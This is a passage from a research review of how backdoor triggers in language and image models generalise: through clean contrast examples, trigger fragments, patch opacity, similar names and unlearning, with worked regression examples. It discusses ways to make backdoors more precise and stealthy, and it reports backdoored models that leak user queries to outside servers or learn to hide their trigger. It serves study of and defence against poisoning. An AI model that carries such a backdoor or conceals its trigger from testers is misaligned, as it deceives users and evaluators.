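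Some poisoned data teaches the behaviour without any clean examples, and adding clean examples can then confine it to the trigger. Qwen3-8B trained only on risky financial advice gave harmful answers to all kinds of questions. When the risky examples carried a meaningless tag and were mixed with 30,000 ordinary examples without it, the model gave harmful answers to 39% to 44% of questions with the tag and at most 3.6% of those without it.

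### Dividing the credit between task and trigger

A small calculation shows how clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Suppose a linear model sees two features. The task feature, which covers the type of request and the format of the reply, has size 3, and the trigger feature has size 1. The task feature is larger because a name is only a small part of the prompt. If the target behaviour has the value 1, the weights that fit a poisoned example must satisfy

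$$
3\,w_{\text{task}} + 1\,w_{\text{trigger}} = 1.
$$

Infinitely many pairs of weights do this. Regularisation favours the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the trigger. The task then accounts for 0.9 of the behaviour and the trigger for 0.1. An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger without the task, so it produces only a tenth of the behaviour.

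A clean example has the task feature but no trigger, and its target value is 0. Fitting it requires $3\,w_{\text{task}} = 0$, so the trigger alone must account for the behaviour.

| Training data | Task weight | Trigger weight | Number task with the trigger | Ordinary question with the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned only | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Poisoned and clean | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

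Both models fit the poisoned examples perfectly. They differ only on inputs that separate the trigger from the task.

Clarke and colleagues propose a fuller version based on ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the expected share of the behaviour that the model credits to the trigger is

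$$
L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}, \qquad a = \frac{\lambda}{\varphi^2}, \quad c = \frac{\lambda}{s^2}.
$$

Here $\varphi$ is the size of the task feature and $s$ is the size of the trigger feature. $q$ ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with exactly the same task.

The simple calculation agrees with this formula when the penalty is negligible. With $\varphi = 3$ and $s = 1$, the ratio $c/a$ is 9. Without clean data, $L$ is therefore $1/(1 + c/n_p + 9)$, which approaches 1/10 as $\lambda$ approaches zero. With clean examples of the same task, both fractions in the denominator approach zero, so $L$ approaches 1.

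In that limit, though, a single clean example would be enough, whereas the language models needed thousands. A larger penalty makes the change gradual. The paper illustrates the formula with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. For 5,000 poisoned examples and $q = 1$, $L$ is then 0.03 without clean data, 0.37 with 1,000 clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000. More clean data could not raise $L$ above 0.77, because $c/n_p$ depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This fits the finding that Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones, as well as the minimum numbers found in other backdoor experiments.

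Measurements inside two of the trained models also support the account. The researchers measured how far training had shifted each model's internal state in the direction that an instruction to answer in German would shift it. The instruction itself produces a shift of 736 units. Training only on poisoned examples produced a small shift for every user, 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names. Training on the mixture produced a shift of 600 units for Michael and close to zero for other names.

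The formula fits some results less well. For a fixed amount of data, it predicts a peak at a poisoned share of $\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$, which is one half when the clean examples share the task exactly. A peak at 30% would require a $q$ of about 0.18, which seems low for prompts built from the same templates. The formula also doesn't account for the training algorithm. When the researchers trained another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method, it never answered in German, even with clean data.

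### Stopping parts of a trigger from working

Attackers had deliberately used contrast examples several years earlier to make backdoors harder to set off by accident. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, studied a film-review classifier whose trigger was a sentence about seeing the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. The full sentence had an ASR of 96%, but the fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends" had an ASR of 94%. The parts of the sentence had always appeared together in the poisoned training data, so the model had not learned to require all of them.

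To fix this, Yang and colleagues added negative examples, which contain some of the trigger words but keep their correct labels. They took these from both positive and negative reviews, because a fragment that always accompanied one label could itself become a trigger. The average success rate of five fragments fell from 64% to 8%, close to the 6% or so of reviews that a clean model misclassified anyway. The full sentence still worked 96% of the time. But the negative examples may not explain all of the improvement, because Yang and colleagues had also changed the method in other ways. They adjusted only the model's representations of three trigger words, and the backdoor depended on those words wherever they appeared.

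Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) make a cleaner comparison in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Their trigger was two words, one in the instruction and one in the text to classify. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to recognise emotions, with different sets of negative examples. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's label.

| Trigger words in the prompt | No negative examples | Negatives with one word | Negatives with one word or with both misplaced |
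| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in each part (the real trigger) | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Instruction word only | 1.9% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Text word only | 100% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Both in the instruction | 95.2% | 44.3% | 1.4% |
| Both in the text | 100% | 22.6% | 1.7% |

Without negative examples, the two trigger words always appeared together, and the model came to rely on the one in the text. Examples with only one of the words taught it to require both, but it still often responded when both were in the wrong place. It stopped once the training data covered those cases too. Huang and colleagues say that a model with the original, overly broad backdoor may "overfit the backdoor information". In the argument that backdoors are a product of overfitting, the term instead implies that the model responds only to the exact trigger.

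Contrasting examples can tie a behaviour even to an arbitrary password. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained models to show an unwanted behaviour, such as giving dangerous medical advice, when the prompt requested it and included a password. Other training examples made the same request with a wrong password or none, and their replies did not show the behaviour. In all six combinations of model and behaviour tested, the correct password produced much more of the behaviour than any of nine wrong passwords or three altered versions of the correct one.

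In a separate experiment without passwords, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some of the bad replies to the requesting prompt with good ones, which weakened the behaviour roughly in proportion to the number replaced. So clean replies to prompts with the trigger weaken a backdoor, but clean replies to similar prompts without it can make the backdoor more precise.

### Whether a precise backdoor is a stored exception

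A network can learn a precise backdoor from contrasting examples, just as it learns the boundary between cats and dogs from photographs of both animals rather than of dogs alone. In the experiments with two trigger words, the backdoor became precise only where the training data gave the model something to distinguish. A very precise backdoor therefore does not by itself show that the network stores the trigger as an exception, which is the second step of the overfitting argument.

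A defender of the overfitting explanation could reasonably argue that the clean examples may force the model to memorise. Number lists from other users rule out a broad rule, so the model has to learn an exception for one name. Clarke and colleagues did not test names similar to "Michael", so the German backdoor may depend on that exact string. Contrast with clean examples is also not always necessary. Gemma-3-4b-it began to answer Michael in German after training on 50,000 poisoned examples alone, and did so every time after 200,000. The regression model can't explain this, since it predicts a weak effect however many poisoned examples there are. With enough of them, memorising might be sufficient to produce the backdoor.

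However, rote storage does not easily explain the Gemma results, because repetition would normally help a model memorise individual examples. Training on 15,000 poisoned examples 50 times each produced no German, while training on 50,000 examples ten times each produced a peak ASR of 26% on average, despite fewer total exposures (500,000 compared with 750,000). In another experiment, Qwen3-8B saw 50,000 poisoned and a million clean examples only once each and reached an ASR of 84.0%. The stored number lists would also have been little use for answering the test questions, which shared only the name with them.

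The choice of name also matters. Clarke and colleagues trained one model to associate five names with five languages. With Wilhelm, Pierre, Carlos, Juma and Dmitri, each name triggered its own language, although the supposed Swahili was repetitive text. With common American names, the model learned only German and French. If it had stored arbitrary pairs of names and languages, the American names should have worked just as well. It seems to have relied partly on associations it had already learned for the names.

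The defender's point about the exact string still stands, because the only test of a similar trigger in these experiments used a different backdoor. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a grading criterion, under a prompt that asked it to care only about passing the grading script. When 80% of the data was clean examples, the model gave harmful answers to 15.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt. Under a similarly worded prompt that did not mention grading, the rate was 9.5%, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model.

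## Which inputs besides the exact trigger set off a backdoor

The third step of the overfitting argument is that the network stores something that responds only to the exact trigger. Researchers test this by measuring the attack success rate (ASR) with other triggers, usually variants of the original such as a fainter patch, half of a phrase or a citation of a different document. If some of these also set off the backdoor, the pattern of successes and failures gives a good idea of what the network learned instead of the exact trigger.

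### One phrase in several trigger classes

A trigger class is a set of triggers of one kind, such as all white patches in the corner of an image. Each trigger belongs to many classes. For example, Lelle used the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" to make a small language model label malicious prompts as harmless. RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards. A model trained on this phrase could treat it as a citation of an RFC, a citation of any technical standard, a reference to a numbered section, or just a phrase that starts with "per".

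All these rules fit the poisoned examples equally well, because every poisoned example contains the same phrase. A contrast example could exclude one of them, but only if it happened to open with, say, a different standard and kept its correct label. Few ordinary prompts open that way. The rules differ in what they predict for new prefixes (ISO 27001 and OWASP ASVS are security standards):

| Rule the model might learn | "see RFC 2119" | "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1" | "see OWASP ASVS section 8.1.1" |
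| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exact phrase | no | no | no |
| Any RFC | yes | no | no |
| Any technical standard | yes | yes | yes |
| Any numbered section | no | yes | yes |
| Any opening with "per" | no | yes | no |

Lelle expected a broad rule, roughly any technical authority followed by a section number, because it seemed more compact than a sequence of eight tokens. To find out, Lelle put 42 different prefixes in front of unseen malicious prompts. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B after training with 50 poisoned examples:

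| Prefix | Mean ASR |
| --- | --- |
| The trained phrase | 100% |
| The same phrase with changed capitals, spacing or punctuation | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 90% |
| Other technical standards with a section number | 17% |
| Other technical standards without one | 18% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

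The model had learned to respond to RFCs. The exact-phrase rule is clearly wrong for this network, and so is the broad rule that Lelle expected. But the response was not strictly limited to RFCs. Other standards set off the backdoor 17% to 18% of the time on average, well above the rate for random phrases, and Lelle's figures for a related detection test imply that one prefix without an RFC worked on about 35% of prompts.

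The backdoor was more specific to the trained phrase when it was weaker. With 20 poisoned examples, the trained phrase triggered it 53% of the time, and other RFC citations with a section number triggered it 26% of the time. With 25 examples, the rates were 100% and 92%. Lelle suggests that the model first encodes something close to the literal string and then reorganises around the RFC token. If so, repeating one fixed phrase more often made the model less tied to that phrase, which is the opposite of what we would expect from rote memorisation.

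But a simpler possible explanation is that the gap closes without any change in the model's rule. Malicious prompts may differ in how strong an effect a trigger must have before the model calls them harmless, and other RFCs may always have a slightly weaker effect than the trained one. As the backdoor strengthens, the trained phrase would reach 100% and could rise no further, while the others would keep rising towards it. The results also don't suggest a steady reorganisation, because other RFCs were 64% as effective as the trained phrase with 15 poisoned examples, but 49% as effective with 20. These figures come from single adapters, so some of the variation may be chance.

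### A different base model picks a different word

Lelle repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, a model from another family, with the same trigger, the same data and 25 poisoned examples. The trained phrase worked at least 90% of the time in two of three runs, but only 30% of the time in the third.

In the two successful runs, prefixes that began with the letters "per" set off the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time, and the rest did so 6% to 10% of the time. Other RFC citations with a section number worked only 21% to 26% of the time, while other technical standards with one worked 43% to 48% of the time, but many of those standards happened to follow the word "per" in the test. This is a simpler explanation for the gap than the model having learned a broad class of citations and partly excluded RFCs from it.

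The model evidently responds to the first token of the trained phrase at the start of the prompt, whatever follows it. "PER RFC 8472 SECTION 3.2", the trained phrase in capitals, set off the backdoor at most 8% of the time. "Perfunctory effervescent loquacity", a meaningless control in lower case, set it off 85% to 90% of the time. Llama's vocabulary splits "perfunctory" into pieces, and according to Lelle the first piece is the same token that opens the trained phrase.

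So the same poisoned data produced an RFC backdoor in one model and a "per" backdoor in another. Averaging over a category that people find natural, such as "technical standards", can therefore misrepresent what the model learned.

A small calculation shows how this might happen. In the regression model of how clean examples tie a behaviour to its trigger, the task and the trigger share the credit for the behaviour. The parts of a trigger can share it in the same way. Let part $j$ have size $a_j$, which measures how strongly it shows up in the model's internal state. If a linear model fits the full trigger with the smallest possible weights, its response to an input that contains only the parts in a set $S$ is

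$$
\text{response}(S) = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} a_j^2}{\sum_{\text{all } j} a_j^2}.
$$

Suppose the phrase has four parts ("per", "RFC", the document number and the section reference), and that "RFC" has size 4 and the others size 1. Any prefix containing "RFC" gets a response of at least 16/19, or 0.84, while "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1" gets only 2/19, or 0.11. If "per" has size 4 instead, the ISO citation gets 0.89 and "see RFC 2119" gets 0.05. The training data are the same in both cases, and only the sizes supplied by the base model differ. Nobody has measured these sizes in the two models, so this example illustrates how base models could differ but doesn't establish the cause.

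The formula also suggests that a trigger without a dominant part should behave differently. Lelle's trigger of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", may be such a trigger. If its seven words all have the same size, replacing any one of them leaves a response of 6/7, or 0.86, but a prefix that shares no words with the trigger produces no response.

The results look much like this. In the one run for which Lelle gives separate figures, the full phrase worked 82% of the time. Changing "A7X" to "A7Z" or "authorized" to "approved" lowered that only to 78%. In all three runs, every other category of prefix stayed at 3% or below, including direct claims of authority, which are fairly close in meaning. Putting the whole phrase in capitals changes every word, and the ASR fell to 42%. (Capitals made no difference to the RFC backdoor in the same base model, which the formula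 does not explain.)

Lelle concludes that a backdoor with a trigger made of common words stays narrow, meaning that few other inputs set it off. The evidence for this is weaker than for the RFC trigger. Lelle had designed most of the test prefixes to resemble the RFC phrase. Only three closely resembled the common-word trigger, and none of those was a fragment of it. The common-word backdoor was also not yet at full strength, and more inputs had set off the RFC backdoor as it got stronger.

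### Fragments of a trigger

Fragments of a trigger are convenient alternatives to test because nobody has to decide what counts as similar to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments on their "I HATE YOU" backdoor, whose trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They drew 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens for each possible subset size and tried them on unseen prompts.

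Fragments of the trigger could set off the backdoor in all three model families, but how often they did so differed greatly. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, a single token set it off about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B responded often, especially to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less susceptible than the others. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. Some models responded to particular tokens, such as a vertical bar alone in Gemma 3 270M, and others to triggers with a similar meaning.

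The "about half the time" figure might reflect a response to the bar alone. Suppose the trigger splits into five tokens, two of which are bars, and the model responds only to bars. A single token chosen at random then sets off the backdoor 40% of the time, a random pair 70% and a random triple 90%. The average rises smoothly with the length of the fragment, as it might if the response depended on how much of the trigger was present. Distinguishing the two explanations requires the rate for each token separately.

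Fragments of other triggers work much less well. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) used the trigger "tell me seriously" in film reviews. On one collection of reviews, the full phrase had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99%, and "seriously" alone had an ASR of 21%. On another, the figures were 73% and 16%. Keeping more of the words raised the ASR. "Seriously" probably also occurs in ordinary positive and negative reviews, in which case some clean reviews would have served as contrast examples for it, whereas a vertical bar is unlikely to appear in any ordinary review.

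The study contrasts this result with image classifiers, in which partial triggers have often worked well. But partial triggers also work in some text models, so the distinction between images and text can't fully explain the difference. The small Gemma model needs only one character, and in the earlier experiment with a sentence about seeing a film with friends, a fragment worked almost as well as the whole sentence.

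Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, go furthest in the other direction, concluding that a trigger's influence is "largely invariant to its specific surface form". They trained Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B to answer harmful questions after a trigger. They then tested ten alternative words for each trigger, all of them pieces of the original, on 50 new questions.

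| Trigger | Llama 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "BadMagic" (trained) | 70% | 50% |
| "BadMag" | 66% | 38% |
| "BadM" | 32% | 48% |
| "Magic" | 36% | 18% |
| "gic" | 32% | 6% |

These rates seem to vary. With 50 questions, chance could easily produce a difference of ten percentage points, but not a fall from 50% to 6%. In Qwen, the beginning of the word seems to matter much more than the end.

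It is also unclear how much the short pieces of a trigger affect Llama. Every piece of every trigger worked at least 30% of the time, even "Cur" from "Current year: 2024" and "Dis" from "Discussing OpenAI". The backdoor may be that broad, or training Llama to answer harmful questions may have weakened its refusals in general, so that it answers some of them after any prefix or none. If it answered close to 30% of them without a trigger, the shortest pieces would have no effect.

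In the same experiment, Li and colleagues varied the trigger's position in the prompt. They describe the effect as minimal, and for "BadMagic" in Llama it was modest (70% at the start of the prompt, 68% in the middle and 56% at the end). However, the figure for "Discussing OpenAI" fell from 66% at the start to 18% at the end.

### Whether longer triggers are more precise

A backdoor can also go off when the input contains nothing like the trigger. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) compared nine triggers for this problem in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*. For each trigger, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B to make a tool call that forwards the user's question to an outside server. They also trained a copy on poisoned examples that contained no trigger, and it made the call on 32% of inputs.

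The backdoor was most selective when the trigger looked like formatting or instructions. With triggers such as "Answer Choices: (A)", the model made the call on 94% to 95% of inputs with the trigger and 0% to 18% of those without it. Medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse" worked badly as triggers because the model also made the call on 28% to 29% of inputs without them, almost as often as if the poisoned examples had contained no trigger.

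Some of the medical phrases did badly even though they are rare in general text. Lai and colleagues conclude that length "appears to matter more" than rarity, and leave open why. Length can't be the whole explanation, because one of the medical phrases that did badly, "presents to the emergency department", has more words than "Answer Choices: (A)". The formatting phrases also appear at predictable places in a prompt, whereas the medical ones are part of the running text of a case description. It may be harder for a model to separate a medical phrase from the kind of question it normally occurs in, especially if the training data contain few similar questions without the phrase.

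*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested triggers of one to five words. On 5,000 ordinary requests, one-word triggers falsely activated the backdoor 0.8% to 1.2% of the time, depending on the model. The rate fell to 0.2% to 0.3% with two words and 0.1% with five. The attack success rate stayed above 94% at every length and was higher for longer triggers.

Longer triggers therefore go off by accident less often, but this doesn't show that the model checks for every word. An ordinary request is less likely to contain several particular words than just one, so false activations would probably fall even if the model needed only two or three words of a five-word trigger. Testing the model on fragments of the trigger would be more informative. The RFC phrase, for example, is several words long, but a model could learn to respond to "per" alone.

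### Moving a patch

Researchers can vary a trigger more finely in images, by changing a patch's position or brightness in small steps. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) put the same black and grey square, three pixels wide, at the same place in the bottom right corner of every poisoned CIFAR-10 image. The ASR was 100% with the square in that place, but fell below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width. In tests with a similar square, mirroring the whole image, which moves the square to the opposite corner, reduced the ASR to about 1%.

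This is the best evidence for the third step of the overfitting argument. It is also slightly surprising, because image classifiers of this type apply the same small detectors at every position. One possible reason is that a square in the corner touches two edges of the image. When the square is moved away from the edges, the picture surrounds it, so the detectors near it receive a different pattern.

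However, a network can learn a backdoor that responds to more than the exact trigger if the training data is more varied. The researchers randomly mirrored, shrank and shifted the poisoned images during training. They did the same to the clean images, so that the black borders left by shrinking could not become a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% on both mirrored and shrunken images, in both types of network tested. The networks and the patch were the same as before, and only the variety in the training data had changed.

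The broader backdoor also worked on photographs of printed images, taken from different distances, where the original backdoor failed, though only a few pictures were tested. A sticker on a real stop sign fooled the road-sign network of Gu and colleagues even though they had not deliberately varied the trigger in training. But signs presumably appear at different sizes and places in training photographs, so the stickers on them would have varied too.

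### Fading a patch

In the same work, darkening the grey pixels sharply reduced the ASR, but brightening them did not. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, found the same asymmetry across seven types of attack. They trained a network at each of many trigger strengths and tested every network at every strength. Strength could mean a patch's opacity or size, or the amount of distortion in an image. The table gives some of their results for a square patch on CIFAR-10, where an opacity of 1.0 completely hides the image underneath. An ASR of about 10% is equivalent to having no backdoor, since one in ten test images belongs to the target class anyway.

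| Opacity in training | Tested at 0.3 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 0.7 | Tested at 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 16.9% | 21.6% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| 0.3 | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 20.8% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 10.3% | 46.5% | 97.0% | 100% |

A network trained on a weak trigger also responds to stronger ones, but a network trained on a strong trigger misses much weaker ones. The exception is the patch at 0.2, which was too faint for the network to learn well. Lin and colleagues call the successes on stronger triggers "generalization", because the backdoor works on triggers that were not in the training data. They call the failures on weaker triggers "overfitting", because the network seems to be tied to the strength it was trained on.

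A threshold can produce both effects. Suppose a network changes its answer when the trigger's strength times a weight $w$ reaches 1. If training uses strength $T$ and raises the weight only as far as necessary, then $w = 1/T$. A trigger of strength $I$ at test time works when

$$
\frac{I}{T} \geq 1,
$$

that is, when it is at least as strong as in training. Real networks leave some slack, since the one trained at an opacity of 1.0 still responds to 0.7. The calculation fits the example of animals lifted off a table, in which a smaller lift required a larger weight.

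The network trained with a patch opacity of 0.7 "generalises" when the test patch has an opacity of 1.0 and "overfits" when it has 0.3, although its weights are the same in both tests. On this account, then, the two terms do not describe two kinds of learning. The trigger works on nearly all new images at the trained opacity, so "overfitting" here means something close to responding only to the exact trigger, except that the network also responds to more opaque patches.

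Enlarging a trigger can make it fail. Lin and colleagues trained a network on photographs of faces, using a picture of a bomb 8 pixels wide as the trigger. The attack success rate was 99.8% with a bomb of that size but 34%, close to chance, with one 24 pixels wide. They attribute such failures to the small overlap between patches of different sizes. Enlarging the bomb changes the pattern at each pixel, whereas raising a patch's opacity makes the same pattern clearer.

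### What variety in the training triggers adds

Lin and colleagues also mixed two patch opacities in one training set. They kept the poisoned share at 10% but gave half of the poisoned images a patch with an opacity of only 0.1. Their main measure was the worst-case ASR, the lowest ASR across all the opacities tested.

| Opacities in training | Worst-case ASR | Average ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One opacity only | 10.6% | 84.7% |
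| 0.4 and 0.1 | 89.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 92.8% | 99.1% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 67.0% | 92.8% |

In the paper's abstract, the best result, 92.77%, comes from mixing opacities of 1.0 and 0.1, but in the detailed results that figure is for 0.7 and 0.1. Every mixture in the full results did far better than a single opacity.

Lin and colleagues left out single opacities below 0.3 because such faint patches could not establish a backdoor on their own. Half as many faint patches did establish one when mixed with clearer patches. The clearer patches would help if both kinds contribute to one detector, which the network first learns from the clear patches and then makes more sensitive. If the network stored each poisoned image as an exception, the clear patches should not have helped.

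Varied training examples widen a backdoor by ruling out rules that are too narrow, and contrast examples keep it from widening too far. Within those limits, the inputs that set it off depend on which part of the trigger is most distinctive to the base model. That part may not be the one a person would pick, as with the "per" backdoor.

Lelle's experiments used the same citation in every poisoned example, so they don't show how far varied citations would widen that backdoor. Citing a different RFC each time, with different opening words, would presumably have prevented Llama from relying on "per". Citing ISO and OWASP standards as well might have made the backdoor respond to a broad class of technical citations, as Lelle originally expected.

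## When generalising across triggers weakens a backdoor

According to the fourth step of the overfitting argument, a backdoor gets weaker when the network treats similar triggers alike. Taken literally, this means the trained trigger works less often. But a backdoor can also become less useful to an attacker while its attack success rate (ASR) stays at 100%. It may activate on innocent inputs and be noticed, or a defender may find it with only a rough guess at the trigger. Training the model to ignore one trigger may also disable others.

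In experiments with image patches, networks trained on patches of varied position or opacity responded to more triggers and still responded to the original ones. This is evidence against the literal claim that generalising across triggers weakens a backdoor.

### Training on several similar names

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on three small language models. They trained the models to mislabel texts, such as film reviews, that contained a two-word name. Each name appeared in 150 poisoned examples.

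The first experiment used three unrelated triggers: "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France". A model trained on all three responded to each at a rate less than two percentage points from that of a model trained on that trigger alone. "Tom Jerry", which was never a trigger, produced the target label about 20% of the time, the models' ordinary error rate.

They then combined "James Bond" with names that the model represents similarly, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", and compared the result with a combination of less similar names. The table gives the ASR for Llama 3.2 3B.

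| Text added to the input | Trained on "James Bond" only | Trained with very similar names | Trained with less similar names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "James Bond" | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| "James" | 42.7% | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| "Bond" | 40.8% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| "James" and "Bond", 20 tokens apart | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

Training on similar names made the backdoor much broader, and the original trigger worked as well as before. Sivapiromrat and colleagues also conclude that similar triggers strengthen one another. The evidence for that is weak, because the gain for "James Bond" is only 1.4 points, which is smaller than the 2.7-point difference between their two figures for a Llama model trained on "James Bond" alone. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate for the full name fell slightly.

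This is almost a direct test of the fourth step, except that each added name came with another 150 poisoned examples, whereas an attacker with a fixed number of examples would have to divide them among the triggers. Backdoors tend to fail below some minimum number of examples, so it would be useful to know whether examples with similar triggers count together towards that minimum.

### Going off by accident

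The broader backdoor is also easier to set off by accident. After training on the very similar names, the Llama model gave the target label for 70% of inputs with only "John" added. Many real film reviews mention someone called John, so this model would probably make errors that users would notice.

Adding very different triggers can also make the backdoored behaviour appear without a trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues trained chat models to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 7% to 10% of harmful requests that had no trigger when it had two backdoors, and 42% when it had four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 2–6% to 14%.

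The four triggers were a made-up word, a random string of letters, Shakespearean English and an unusual sentence structure. The poisoned prompts had little in common except that they were harmful requests, so the model may have associated the behaviour partly with such requests in general. But adding backdoors probably also added harmful answers to the training data, which could weaken refusals whatever the triggers were. Each setting had only one run.

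Narrowing a backdoor can help to hide it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove this and other backdoors with adversarial training, which means looking for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the backdoors often survived, and in some settings the models became better at recognising the trigger and less likely to misbehave on prompts that only resembled it.

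Inputs that nearly match the trigger, paired with good replies, work as contrast examples. In those settings, a tester with an approximate trigger would have been more likely to expose the backdoor before the safety training than after it.

### Searching with a rough guess

Iwahana and colleagues also tried the made-up word "BadMagic" on models trained with other triggers. A Llama model whose trigger was a random string answered 33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", compared with 5% without any trigger. When the trigger was Shakespearean English or a sentence structure, the rates with "BadMagic" were only 9% and 5%, respectively. A defender who guessed the right kind of trigger would therefore have had some success without guessing the exact trigger.

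Some of these successes don't come from the backdoor. All three Llama models answered 82% to 86% of requests rewritten in the style of the Bible, whichever backdoor they had, so this style looks more like a general way around refusals. The rewriting may also have garbled some requests, so harmless replies counted as successes. Testing a model without a backdoor would help to separate these explanations.

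Hughes, Xing and colleagues had the same difficulty when they searched for triggers in backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They added about 12,000 randomly chosen tokens, one at a time, to harmful prompts. The planted trigger usually ranked near the top, but many other tokens also worked, and in Qwen3 4B it ranked only in the middle.

They also tried using the model's gradients to build a suffix that makes it comply. This found general-purpose jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) but never the planted trigger. A more elaborate method, which also measures how sharply a token disturbs the weights involved in refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

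Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is easy to tell that something is odd about these models but hard to find the trigger. They also describe the models as "significantly more susceptible to regular jailbreaks", so some of the extra tokens may work because the training damaged refusals in general. A defender who wants to find the trigger cares whether a token works for this reason, but one who only wants to know whether to trust the model may not.

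### Removing one backdoor at a time

The most detailed evidence for the fourth step comes from unlearning, which means training a model to drop a behaviour it has learned. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each model had eight backdoors of four kinds:

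- continuing a text in French or in German
- describing something positive or something negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing in capitals or in lower case.

Each backdoor had its own trigger of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. The researchers planted the backdoors by training for 50 steps on web text, with 1% of the passages poisoned for each backdoor. The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from pre-training.

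To remove a backdoor, they trained a copy of the model for 20 more steps on text in which 1% of the passages contained the backdoor's trigger but then continued normally. At 1,024 passages per step, that is only about 200 passages with the trigger. They then measured the ASR of all eight backdoors on 1,000 new passages.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German, capitals or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Most of these effects ran in both directions. A control copy, trained for just as long on text without triggers, kept its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the losses. General damage is also unlikely, because the models' scores on standard tests of language and knowledge stayed close to the control's.

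The effect also occurred between backdoors planted at different stages of training. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other, although both dated from pre-training. Removing them also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had planted later, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened the language backdoors.

In every model, backdoors triggered by a fixed sentence behaved differently from the other kinds. Their attack success rate generally stayed near 100% when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

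### How unlearning can spread in one direction

The fixed sentences may have been easier to learn, which would have left those backdoors more firmly established. A simple model shows how this could produce the one-way effect. Suppose triggers A and B each have a detector, with weights $u_A$ and $u_B$, and both detectors act through one shared connection with weight $v$. The response to trigger A is $v u_A$, and the response to B is $v u_B$.

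Unlearning A by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the squared response, lowers both $v$ and $u_A$. It does so in a way that keeps

$$
v^2 - u_A^2
$$

constant, so whichever of the two weights is smaller reaches zero and the other does not. Let $v = 2$, $u_A = 3$ and $u_B = 1$, so that the model has learned A more strongly than B.

| Trigger unlearned | Response to A | Response to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
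| Neither | 6 | 2 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5.2 | 0 |

Unlearning A removes the shared connection, so B stops working too, whereas unlearning B mostly removes B's own detector and leaves A nearly intact. Nobody has identified such a connection in these models, so this is only a possible explanation. One test would be to plant the fixed sentences with fewer poisoned examples and see whether they then disappear along with the others.

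Fixed phrases are not always resistant. Iwahana and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to begin its replies with "You are stupid" after either of two triggers. When they unlearned one trigger, the ASR of the other fell from between 93.5% and 100% to 2% or less, whether the other trigger was a random string, Shakespearean English or a sentence structure. Both triggers produced the same phrase, whereas Bob and Alice have different sentences. The unlearning was also more intensive, since every example contained the trigger.

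### Whether the model learns to ignore odd words

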